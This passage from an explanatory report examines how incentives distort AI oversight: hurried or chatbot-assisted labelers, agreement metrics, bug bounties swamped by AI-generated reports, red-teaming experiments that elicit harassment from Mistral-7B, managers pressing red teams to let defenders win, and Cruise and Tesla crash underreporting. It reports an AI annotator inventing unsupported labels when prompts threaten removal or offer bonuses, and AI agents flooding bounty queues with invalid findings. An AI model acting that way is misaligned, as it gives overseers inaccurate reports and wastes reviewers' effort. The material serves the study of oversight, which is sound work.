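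| | No chatbot, 10 minutes | No chatbot, 30 minutes | Chatbot, 10 minutes | Chatbot, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Main ideas recalled, out of seven | 2.11 | 2.99 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Correct judgments about the documents | 36.9% | 45.3% | 34.1% | 39.5% |
| Correct judgments of trustworthiness alone | 35.3% | 44.3% | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| Factual statements judged correctly | 50.0% | 57.9% | 50.3% | 59.4% |

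The essay score is mainly a count of valid arguments and references to the documents, with points off for mistakes. Among people without a chatbot, those who had 30 minutes scored twice as high as those who had 10. They were also better at judging whether a document was relevant and trustworthy, and which side it took.

Part of that gap may come from unread documents, because Zhi and colleagues counted participants' judgments of a document as wrong if they said they had not read it. A labeler who has read only one of two answers still has to choose between them, and the rating will not show that the other went unread.

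Although more time improved some results, it made essays written without a chatbot more one-sided. The gap between the number of arguments for and against the settlement grew from 2.49 to 4.41, though people with more time also made more arguments, which leaves more room for a gap. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking differed only slightly between the groups. If labelers are similar, asking them how carefully they worked will reveal little about how much a timer harmed their work.

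The experiment measured how much worse people did in a hurry, but not whether their mistakes tended toward the same one of the two answers. A related 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, cited in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), found that people working with AI rely more heavily on an initial suggestion when they have less time to decide. If many labelers see the same suggestion, it will pull them toward the same answer.

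### When one answer takes more work

In their own experiment, Beck and colleagues studied a common way of saving labelers' time, in which an AI system suggests a label and a person accepts or corrects it. They asked 2,784 Prolific workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

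The experiment randomly varied three conditions. Some participants had to correct any figure they rejected, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect, which made no difference later. Half the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would receive a 75p bonus on top of the basic £1.95.

People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. The effect on rejections was also modest, but it shows that extra work shifted people's errors toward accepting wrong figures without increasing the total number of errors. An auditor who tracked only accuracy would have missed that shift.

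A developer could create the same imbalance by accident. If labelers must explain every fault they report but can mark an answer as fault-free with one click, the fastest way to finish is to report no faults. Beck and colleagues set no time limit, and a tight AET would presumably make that shortcut more tempting.

The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, possibly because it was small. Someone with an average chance of reaching the top 10% could expect to gain 7.5 pence, about 4% of the basic pay. People may also have lacked knowledge rather than effort. They caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A bonus would not help a labeler who was never trained for the task.

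Beck and colleagues describe mixed results in earlier research on paying online workers. Some studies found that pay for performance increased workers' engagement, while others found no effect. Higher fixed payments did not consistently produce better labels, and the results depended on the task.

None of this refutes Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that paying for volume draws effort away from care, because Beck and colleagues' bonus rewarded accuracy and every participant received exactly ten tables. Participants could gain from rushing only by finishing early and moving on to another study, whereas a labeler paid per item can gain from rushing throughout the workday.

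Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time on the task and accuracy. After they adjusted for other differences between participants, slower workers were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures. These results don't isolate the effect of haste, because participants set their own pace and a slow worker may be careful or confused. Measuring how a time limit affects preference ratings would require randomly assigning limits to people who are comparing answers, which neither Beck and colleagues nor Zhi and colleagues did.

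Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics such as age. About half of the participants had taken a survey about automation a week before the task, and the more skeptical half of this group caught more wrong suggestions. The participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the enthusiasts. A company that hires labelers who like AI may get checks that are too lenient in the same way, even without time pressure.

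### Labelers who ask a chatbot

Zhi and colleagues' results suggest why a hurried labeler might hand the task to a chatbot, even though most companies that pay for human judgment do not want a chatbot's opinion. Participants given only ten minutes wrote better essays when they had the chatbot from the start than when they got it near the end. With 30 minutes, early access had no such advantage, and people who began on their own tended to do better.

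*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used them for open-ended questions. Both figures are for written answers. The rate for ratings may be lower, because using a chatbot saves less effort on clicking A or B than on writing a paragraph.

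Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen responses they believed a chatbot had written. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%, perhaps because they are better at spotting such answers or have run more studies. These figures don't measure how many of the answers chatbots wrote. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

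The problem matters for AI oversight because 58 of the 100 experienced researchers had used online workers to evaluate model outputs, and 38 had used them to collect training data. Of the 44 who found machine-written answers, just over half excluded them, and six kept them in the data with no special treatment.

Researchers most often recognized a chatbot's work by its style or by an unusually fast response. A rating has no prose style, so speed is the only clue left, and it can't distinguish a labeler who uses a chatbot from one who clicks at random. A labeler can also avoid looking fast by waiting before submitting. Detection is unreliable even for written answers. Scale AI's supervisors were advised to use ZeroGPT, a program that tries to recognize ChatGPT's writing, but Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from machine-assisted ones in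 this kind of data.

A chatbot could decide many ratings even if only a minority of labelers consult it. Suppose three labelers vote on each pair of answers, and each independently has a 34% chance of consulting the same chatbot. At least two will consult it on about 27% of pairs. If it gives them the same advice and they follow it, that advice decides the majority vote on those pairs. The 34% comes from written answers, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate.

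Agreement between labelers, the usual check on their work, could make the problem harder to see. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement can overstate label quality when the labelers have all seen the same AI suggestion. Labelers who secretly ask the same chatbot would agree for the same reason, and their quality scores might rise. A developer who bought human ratings as an independent check on an AI judge might then be comparing one language model with another.

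### Answering for the reviewer

When companies score labelers by how often they agree with others, labelers have a reason to predict the usual answer. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews ways of measuring agreement and cautions that agreement indicates reliability but is not an absolute measure of quality. Raw agreement is especially misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If 5% of a chatbot's answers contain a dangerous error, a labeler who marks every answer as safe will agree 95% of the time with a colleague who makes no mistakes.

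Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The careful colleague says "safe" 95% of the time and the other labeler always does, so they agree on 95% of items, which is also the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.95) / 0.05, or zero, which exposes the labeler who never flags anything. But a labeler who has learned which errors the reviewer notices and flags only those would get an excellent score.

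There is little evidence that human labelers give the ratings they expect a reviewer to accept instead of the ones they believe are right. They have an incentive to do so, since OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labelers partly by how well their labels agreed with its own researchers' labels, and Scale AI sorted its contractors by perceived quality. But a rating does not record what the labeler privately believed. Similar information was missing from police reports when officers wrote what a sergeant would accept, and it took recordings, admissions and the original calls to recover it.

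Researchers can test AI annotators more easily, because they can change one sentence of the instructions and nothing else. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, did this with three commercial models. They wrote short texts about ordinary people with celebrities' names. One text mentioned only that a person called Sheryl Crow liked long walks and had a vegetable garden. The models had to label the person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied. If the text gave no information, the correct label was "cannot determine".

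OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna labeled some of these people with the celebrity's details. Wang and Song then added a sentence to the prompt. One version promised a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine". Another warned that experts would check the labels and that "annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project". A third told the model to work as fast as it could. The table shows how many percentage points higher the rate of unsupported labels was for celebrity names than for invented names.

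| Added to the prompt | Occupation | Age group | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Instruction to work fast | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Threat of removal for low accuracy | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for a specific answer | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |

The bonus directly rewarded the wrong behavior, so its effect is not very surprising. The threat is more troubling because it reads like an ordinary demand for accuracy but made the labels less valid. With no added sentence, 98.6% of the unsupported labels for celebrity names were true of the celebrity, so an auditor who checked them against an encyclopedia would have passed almost all of them. Wang and Song suggest that the model treated accuracy as being right about the world, when the task was to report what the text contained.

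The models reacted differently. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never filled in a celebrity's occupation, age or country when the text omitted it, whatever reward or threat the prompt contained. GPT-5.6 Luna, too, followed the text when it contradicted known facts about the celebrity. Problems arose only when the text omitted the information, which is when an annotator has to be willing to give no answer. Gender was harder for all three models, which often guessed it from the first name. Under the threat, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of correctly declining to guess fell from 67.7% to 49.8%.

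Replacing each name with a placeholder eliminated the celebrity effect. A reminder that the person might merely share a famous name also eliminated it, but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on texts that did indicate gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, partly because the model declined to answer more often.

These results are not evidence of how people respond to the same sentences, because a human labeler can lose income and the models could not. But developers who replace human labelers with models may well reuse the instructions they wrote for people, including warnings about removal and orders not to skip. A warning about removal made the labels worse for one of the three models, and a developer would have discovered this only by testing texts with no right answer.

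## How do bounties and release deadlines shape what red-teamers report?

Bounties, which pay red-teamers for each failure they find, can push them to report more failures, while an approaching release can push them to report fewer. The best figures on bounties come from software security, where companies have long paid outsiders to report flaws in code. The evidence on deadlines comes mostly from interviews with red-teamers.

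### What happened to software bug bounties

Millions of programs use curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. The curl project began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019, and its leader, Daniel Stenberg, long considered the bounty a success. By July 2025 he had changed his mind. He wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the project was getting about two reports a week, and that about 5% of them described a genuine vulnerability while about 20% were "AI slop", worthless text from a chatbot. He suspected that chatbots had helped with many of the other bad reports.

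Sending a report pays off on average when

qR > k

where R is the reward, q is the chance that the project accepts the report, and k is what the report costs to write. If the reward is $500 and the chance of acceptance is 1%, a report is worth $5 to its sender. Two hours of work for $5 is a bad bargain, but a minute with a chatbot is a good one. The project's reviewers then have to read the 99 reports that fail.

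Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programs for other organizations, found that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, even excluding legitimate reports from people working in the traditional way. It blamed inexperienced researchers who let AI agents submit findings unchecked, and automated systems that sent near-identical reports in bulk. Some accounts filed common types of finding as soon as a program opened, before showing that the flaw did any harm. Bugcrowd also linked a number of accounts to security firms that sent thin reports under several fake identities and seemed to be training their own AI systems on which ones it accepted. Its reviewers were in effect labeling data for these firms without pay.

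Programs responded by changing their rewards, penalties, and submission rules. The curl project closed its bounty on February 1, 2026, and reopened to reports a month later without monetary rewards, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). At Bugcrowd, ten invalid reports in a row now trigger a review and can bring a 30-day suspension, and people who submit ten or more have to prove their identity. Apple capped open reports, which raised concerns that credible warnings would be delayed, according to Ticong's *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (2026). Google began to favor short reports containing little more than a working demonstration of the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. This rule burdens honest reporters less than dishonest ones because it is hard to demonstrate a bug that does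 not exist.

Asking people how they had found a bug worked less well. Stenberg had added a question about AI use to curl's form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banning offenders also did little, because they could open a new account the next day.

After curl reopened, the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg said that slop was no longer a problem, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI help. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16%, about its level before the slop, and more of the remaining reports identified ordinary bugs. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

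A higher share of valid reports did not mean less work. At two reports a week with 5% valid, the project would get one valid report and 19 invalid ones in ten weeks. At four a week with 15% valid, it would get six valid and 34 invalid. By October the maintainers were so overloaded that the project moved all low- and medium-severity reports into the open, where anyone could help assess them. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions over the last few years had quickly turned out to be below high severity. He doesn't say how serious the senders had claimed they were, so the figure doesn't show how many exaggerated.

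The end of the payments may not explain the improvement, because the AI tools were getting better at the same time. Stenberg asked people on other projects whether they saw the same trend, in what he called an unscientific poll, and people from more than two dozen projects said yes, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel. A change in curl's rewards cannot explain the trend in those projects. But Google's bug bounty for its open-source software was still paying for flaws when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on October 1, 2026. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the "vast majority" were invalid, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Better tools had not ended slop everywhere, and money probably still attracted it.

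Bounties for AI failures are probably harder to police than bounties for software bugs. A maintainer can usually check a reported bug by running a demonstration of it. A chatbot may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, so a reviewer who gets a refusal can't conclude that the red-teamer made the finding up. Rating the severity of a bad answer also takes more judgment. Both differences give red-teamers more room to exaggerate, but this is an inference from software bounties.

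### Paying red-teamers for something new

If every success pays the same, it makes sense for red-teamers to find one weakness and exploit it repeatedly. A company could instead pay more for failures that nobody else has found. Walter's dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), reports two experiments on this idea. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

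The researchers recruited 521 Americans through Prolific in April 2025 and another 554 in July. Each participant held three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model with loose safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text. Software scored every reply for harassment from 0 to 1. It also converted each reply into 1,536 numbers, so that replies with similar meanings would have similar numbers. Each reply then received a novelty score from 0 to 1, equal to its distance from the most similar earlier reply obtained by anyone in the same group. This comparison excluded replies from the participant's current chat.

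The control group saw only the harassment score, and the best score in each chat determined the bonus. The novelty group saw both scores and earned a bonus based on harassment multiplied by novelty. Novelty is at most 1, so multiplying by it could only reduce the bonus, and the novelty group may have tried less hard because they expected less money. In July the researchers therefore counted novelty on a scale from 1 to 2 when they calculated the bonus, so that the novelty group earned at least as much as the control group for an equally harassing reply. If novelty pay had the same effect in both experiments, the amount of money probably did not cause it.

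The table gives averages for the reply with the highest combined score in each chat.

| | April, paid for harassment | April, paid for novelty too | July, paid for harassment | July, paid for novelty too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Messages sent per chat | 9.29 | 8.47 | 9.72 | 9.54 |

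Walter had predicted that novelty pay would raise the combined score, but it fell by about a fifth in both experiments. Participants paid for novelty got much less harassing text out of the model, and what they got was hardly more novel. In April they also sent fewer messages, possibly because they expected to earn less. In July the two groups sent about the same number, but the score gap remained.

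Walter's description of a "backfiring effect" overstates the evidence that the combined score fell. If novelty pay made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large in either direction about 5% of the time in April and 7% in July. The evidence for a fall in harassment is stronger, with corresponding chances of 0.5% and 1.6%.

Paying for novelty made participants' messages only slightly more varied. In April, the messages' average distance from the center of their group was 0.924, compared with 0.921 for the control group, and the difference in July was even smaller. Walter thinks that having two goals divided participants' attention. The novelty group got less harassment from the model than the control group even when both used the same approach. Participants could also see from the novelty score that a reply resembled earlier ones, but not where else to look.

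Novelty pay produced more of the combined score per pound of bonus in April, but less in July. An earlier draft, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, presented the April result as a gain in efficiency. In the dissertation, Walter calls it an artifact of the payment formula, which a single reply can illustrate. Suppose a reply scores 0.5 for harassment and 0.4 for novelty, so its combined score is 0.20, and the largest bonus in the control group is £1.

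| Pay scheme | Bonus for this reply | Combined score per £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment only | 0.5 × £1 = 50p | 0.40 |
| Novelty from 0 to 1 (April) | 0.5 × 0.4 × £1 = 20p | 1.00 |
| Novelty from 1 to 2 (July) | 0.5 × 1.4 × £1 = 70p | 0.29 |

The reply is identical in all three rows. April's scheme looks efficient because it pays less for the same work, and a company could get the same apparent gain by cutting everyone's bonus.

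The experiments also cast some doubt on the worry that ordinary bounties produce duplicates. People paid for novelty got replies about as novel, on average, as people who weren't. They did modestly better only when Walter counted just the replies above a minimum level of harassment. Perhaps three chats were too few for people to start repeating one trick, and a professional who spends weeks on a bounty might behave differently. Participants also couldn't exaggerate, because software scored the replies, so the experiments test how pay affects the search for failures but not how honestly people describe them.

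Skill mattered more than the pay scheme. When Walter divided participants by how much they earned in bonuses, the top half produced nearly all of the combined score under both schemes. Most people relied on obvious approaches, although some less common ones worked much better. He recommends recruiting skilled testers, training them, and paying for novelty only above a minimum level of harm. The participants were online workers testing one weak model for one kind of harm, so the advice may not apply to experts testing a frontier model.

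### When the company wants the defenders to win

Red-teamers employed by a developer, or by a firm it hires, work for people who have an interest in the release going ahead. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. They recruited participants through social networks and referrals from other participants. The group included staff at technology companies, two red-teamers from outside contractors, a product manager, five university researchers and an expert on crisis management. More than half had less than a year of experience.

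Eleven said that red-teaming started after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes to a nearly finished product. One of the contractors recalled that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders, or "blue team", win to avoid trouble later.

The other contractor had helped test a weather prediction system. His team made it produce reports of invented disasters, and at first the managers were pleased because they thought the material might be useful for social media promotion. Then the team got far enough into the system to pause the sensors that fed it. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he told the interviewers. He said the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

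An engineer on an app for trying on clothes and makeup described a milder conflict. The early results were too poor for release on Apple's App Store, which put the team under pressure. Colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

The contractors' accounts are the clearest examples of outcome pressure in the study, perhaps because contractors depend on clients rehiring them. But two people are too few to establish a pattern. Ren and colleagues did not check anyone's account against the test records, and they do not include managers' versions of these events.

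Some employers got tests to show no problems by narrowing what they tested. One interviewee received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. Another, at a social media company, said his team discussed only the keywords assigned to them and had no broader goal. A chatbot can pass such a test and still give dangerous advice in words not on the list. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to avoid being the least compliant in the industry, because regulators would go after the company that was.

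Even well-meant instructions can leave gaps in testing. A manager told one red-teamer to use his imagination and avoid methods already described online, reasoning that the engineers would have fixed those. This works roughly like a bounty that pays only for new findings, except that the reward is approval instead of money. If the engineers had not fixed the known methods, nobody on the team would find out.

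### Who does the testing

Red-teamers find it harder to insist on a bad result when the people who want a good one are more senior and more numerous. In one government project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The contractor whose boss had dropped the hint said that being outnumbered put his side under social pressure throughout.

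Ren and colleagues call red-teaming "marginalized labor" because companies give it little status and often assign it to people with little power. Much of the work involves looking at disturbing material, and most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman said her team had once been mostly men, but the men who found AI-generated pornography distressing had moved to other work or left. Managers considered women more "stable" and gradually gave the task to them.

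None of this measures the effect on reports. Teams plausibly lose experienced testers, and those who remain have learned that people who complain end up out of the job. A tired or distressed tester may also stop at the first sign of a problem without exploring how bad it gets, which would make the problem look less serious than it is. The study's evidence for these effects on reports is indirect at best, and much weaker than its evidence that the work harms people.

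### A short test and a false report

A deadline can lead to a clean result without anyone misreporting. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one of every 1,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts reveal it at least once is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

A team that makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of finding the fault. If the company moves the release to an earlier date and the team has time for only 300, the chance falls to 26%, and the team will usually be able to report truthfully that it found nothing.

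The team can't truthfully say that the fault does not exist. As a rule of thumb, if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. That is 1% for 300 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000. These limits apply only to attempts like the ones the team made, so 3,000 variations on one idea reveal little about a different idea.

A fault that no tester triggered resembles a burglary that the victim never reported to the police. Nobody falsified anything, and an auditor who compares the logs with the reports will find no discrepancy. In police terms, a tester who triggers the fault and leaves it out of the report has under-recorded it, and one who writes it up as a harmless quirk has downgraded it. In both cases, an auditor could see what happened from the conversation log. The contractors' accounts fall between the untriggered fault and the misreported one. An order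 to stop attacking limits what the team can find afterwards, but it falsifies the record only if the final report leaves out what the team had already found. Ren and colleagues do not say whether it did.

When a test is too short, the developer can give the testers more time, or at least state what they left out, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. More time would not help a team whose manager doesn't want it to find any problems.

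### Two teams and a missing denominator

Red-teamers usually save only the attempts that work. This may be enough for repairing a model, but it makes the number of successes nearly impossible to interpret. For example, Team A might earn a bounty for each success against one model, while Team B, on a fixed salary, tests another model shortly before its release.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
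| Reports filed | 60 | 5 |
| Reports that hold up on review | 45 | 5 |
| Different faults behind those reports | 6 | 5 |
| Attempts made | 3,000 | 100 |
| Hours worked | 300 | 10 |
| Valid successes per 100 attempts | 1.5 | 5 |

Team A's model looks 12 times worse by number of reports. After a reviewer removes the invalid reports and groups the duplicates, the models look about equal, with six faults in one and five in the other. Team B's model fails more than three times as often per attempt. A manager could use the first row to argue for releasing Team B's model, but the last row favors Team A's.

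The last row can also mislead. Team A may have spent most of its attempts repeating a trick that worked, or hunting for rare faults after it had found the easy ones. It might have found four of its six faults in the first ten hours, in which case the two models did about equally well under equal effort. To check this, someone has to record who made each attempt and when, since an expert gets more done in an hour than a beginner. They also have to define an attempt, for example as a chat or as a single message. Walter's participants sent about nine messages per chat, so if one message succeeds, the success rate is 100% per chat but about 11% per message.

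None of these rates predicts how often the model will fail for ordinary users, most of whom are not trying to break it.

The number of attempts also helps distinguish a short test from a dishonest one. If Team B's manager stops the work after 40 attempts, the team will probably have about two successes, and the success rate will still be about 5%. If the manager instead lets the team finish but persuades it to drop three of its five reports, the team will also report two successes, but the rate will fall to 2%. A reader who sees only "two successful attacks" can't tell these cases apart. Adding the number of attempts shows the difference, but it makes the second result look better, as the manager wanted. Only the saved conversations reveal the three missing reports.

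Bug bounties record more than this, because a program can count the reports it rejects. Those counts showed Stenberg that the share of genuine reports had fallen and then recovered. But the share describes the people sending reports and is weak evidence of how secure curl is, since nobody knows how many hours they searched or how many people found nothing. In *Daniel's week* (December 5, 2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were still numerous but harder to count, because most now arrive in public on GitHub, where the project keeps its code.

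Walter's software saved every reply, so his experiments show how much unsuccessful attempts can matter. Across all participants in April, novelty pay lowered the combined score from 0.092 to 0.072. But among replies that scored at least 0.5 for harassment, the novelty group did better, at 0.330 against 0.310. Novelty pay had produced more attempts that got almost nothing out of the model. A company that saved only successful attempts would have missed these and concluded that paying for novelty worked.

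## When do people and companies leave AI incidents unreported?

For a regulator to learn that an AI system has failed in use, an employee who notices the failure has to tell a manager, and the company has to tell the regulator. If employees report half of the incidents they see, and companies pass on half of those, the regulator learns of a quarter.

Outsiders can best check whether companies leave incidents unreported in automated driving, because a crash leaves evidence the company does not control, such as police files, injured people and local news stories.

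### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath it, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

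The next day, Cruise employees described the crash to three regulators without mentioning the dragging. On a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, they tried to show a video of the crash, but the part with the dragging did not play, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) saw footage that ended when the car first stopped. A staff member at the state's utilities commission, which also regulates taxi services, later declared that a Cruise employee had said by phone that the car stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance (California Public Utilities Commission (2023)).

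Cruise's written reports had the same gap. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, the company filed reports on October 3 and October 11, and both left out everything after the first stop. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on November 3.

Yet Cruise had given NHTSA a full copy of the video on October 3, before filing the first written report, so the agency had evidence contradicting the report from the day it arrived. The California DMV had no full copy. It learned of the dragging from "another government agency", according to its *Order of Suspension* (2023), and a DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the agency was NHTSA. The DMV asked for the rest of the footage, received it on October 13 and suspended Cruise's permit on October 24. The omission was discovered because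 a camera had recorded the crash and two regulators compared what they had been told.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. Some employees had known about the dragging but had not told the colleagues due to brief regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Those colleagues found out while watching the video with officials. This first failure, between employees, cannot explain the October 11 report, because the people who had dealt with regulators had seen the footage by then.

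According to Cruise's summary, the law firm blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated processes, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. In the criminal case, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Neither the summary nor the criminal case establishes that a manager told anyone to leave out the dragging. So although there is good evidence that the report was incomplete, the evidence that pressure caused the omission is weaker.

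Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case if the company met their conditions for three years. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise also paid the utilities commission $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. Cruise had originally proposed $75,000. The three payments total about $2.1 million. Losing the permit probably harmed Cruise more than the payments did, since it had to stop all commercial driving on California's public roads.

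Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details about the driving system to four of them. Those crashes happened at low speed and nobody was badly hurt. Cruise did this review itself, and an outsider might have found more incomplete reports.

### Tesla's late reports

The rule that Cruise broke, NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, requires companies to report certain crashes of driverless cars. It also covers cars with driver assistance that a human has to supervise, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. A crash falls under the order if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, so a company that finds out late can report late without breaking the rule.

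NHTSA relaxed the order in an amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most severe crashes, and they can report the others monthly, according to a May 2026 NHTSA notice. They have to report less severe crashes of driverless cars only if the damage exceeds $1,000. They no longer have to send scheduled updates when they have learned nothing new, or file a monthly report when they have had no crashes.

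These changes reduce paperwork, but two of them make it easier to leave out crashes. A company that wanted to hide its only crash used to have to state in writing that it had none, and now it can file nothing. The damage threshold also means that someone at the company must estimate the cost of a dented door, much as a New York officer estimates the value of a stolen laptop. The new rules alone could explain a fall in reported crashes after June 2025.

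In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because it had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla submitted many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

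NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated September 25, lists about 120 of the late reports. In it, NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every reportable crash that it had learned of from customers' claims and never reported. That request would have covered the crashes that matter most here, those with no report, but NHTSA left it out of a revised letter sent on October 10. In the revised letter, NHTSA asked how Tesla handles a customer's complaint or lawsuit when the car's data do not support the allegation. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency knew about from an article in The Independent. Tesla may have had a good reason not to report it, for example if its data showed that the system was off.

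The public does not know the answer. Tesla replied on November 21 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret forever. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla argues that competitors could learn from its methods and that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a finding or penalty in the inquiry. The law allows fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, so a report filed 100 days late could in theory bring a fine of about $2.8 million.

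In a separate investigation into crashes in glare, fog and dust, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA concluded in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that this "could have led to under-reporting". One of the crashes killed someone on November 28, 2023, and Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024, 212 days later. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired. NHTSA does not say when Tesla first learned of the crash. If Tesla learned of it only that June, it complied with the reporting rule, but drivers had still used the old software in the meantime.

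Crashes can also go unreported because a car's automatic reporting fails. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out in a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026) that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. Automatic reporting could therefore miss some of the worst crashes, even if nobody intends to hide them.

Tesla accounts for nearly 4,000, or about 85%, of the driver-assistance crashes that companies have reported (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). This doesn't establish that its system is more dangerous. Lambert, a frequent critic of the company, accepts that Tesla drivers probably cover the most miles with such systems, and the reporting order does not require companies to report miles. A company whose cars send crash data automatically will also learn of and report more crashes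 than one that waits for customers to complain, so it may look worse because it monitors its cars better.

Tesla withholds the written description of the crash from the public in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, by Lambert's count, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. NHTSA still sees the descriptions, so this is secrecy rather than under-reporting, but it makes outside checks much harder. Lambert has identified some of the fatal crashes by matching the time, city and vehicle in each report to crashes in the local press. This method adds detail only to crashes that Tesla reported. To find an unreported crash, someone has to start from the news stories and check for a matching report, as NHTSA did with the crash that killed four.

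### When each company decides what counts

California also required companies testing self-driving cars with a human at the wheel to tell the DMV each year how often the human took over or the system handed back control, whether or not there was a crash. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per "disengagement," the term for either event.

The rule covered failures of the technology and cases in which safety required the driver to take over. Each company judged for itself whether safety had required a takeover. If a test driver grabbed the wheel near a cyclist, one company might report it, while another might run a simulation, conclude that the car would have stopped in time and not report the takeover.

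Apple's report for 2018 shows how much this judgment could matter. By its original method, Apple's cars averaged about 1.1 miles per takeover. From July, Apple also separately counted "important" takeovers, which might have prevented a crash or a traffic violation, and found 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The cars may have improved during the year, but almost certainly not by a factor of 1,800. Apple disclosed the change, but a reader who saw only the second figure could not have compared Apple with a company that used the first method.

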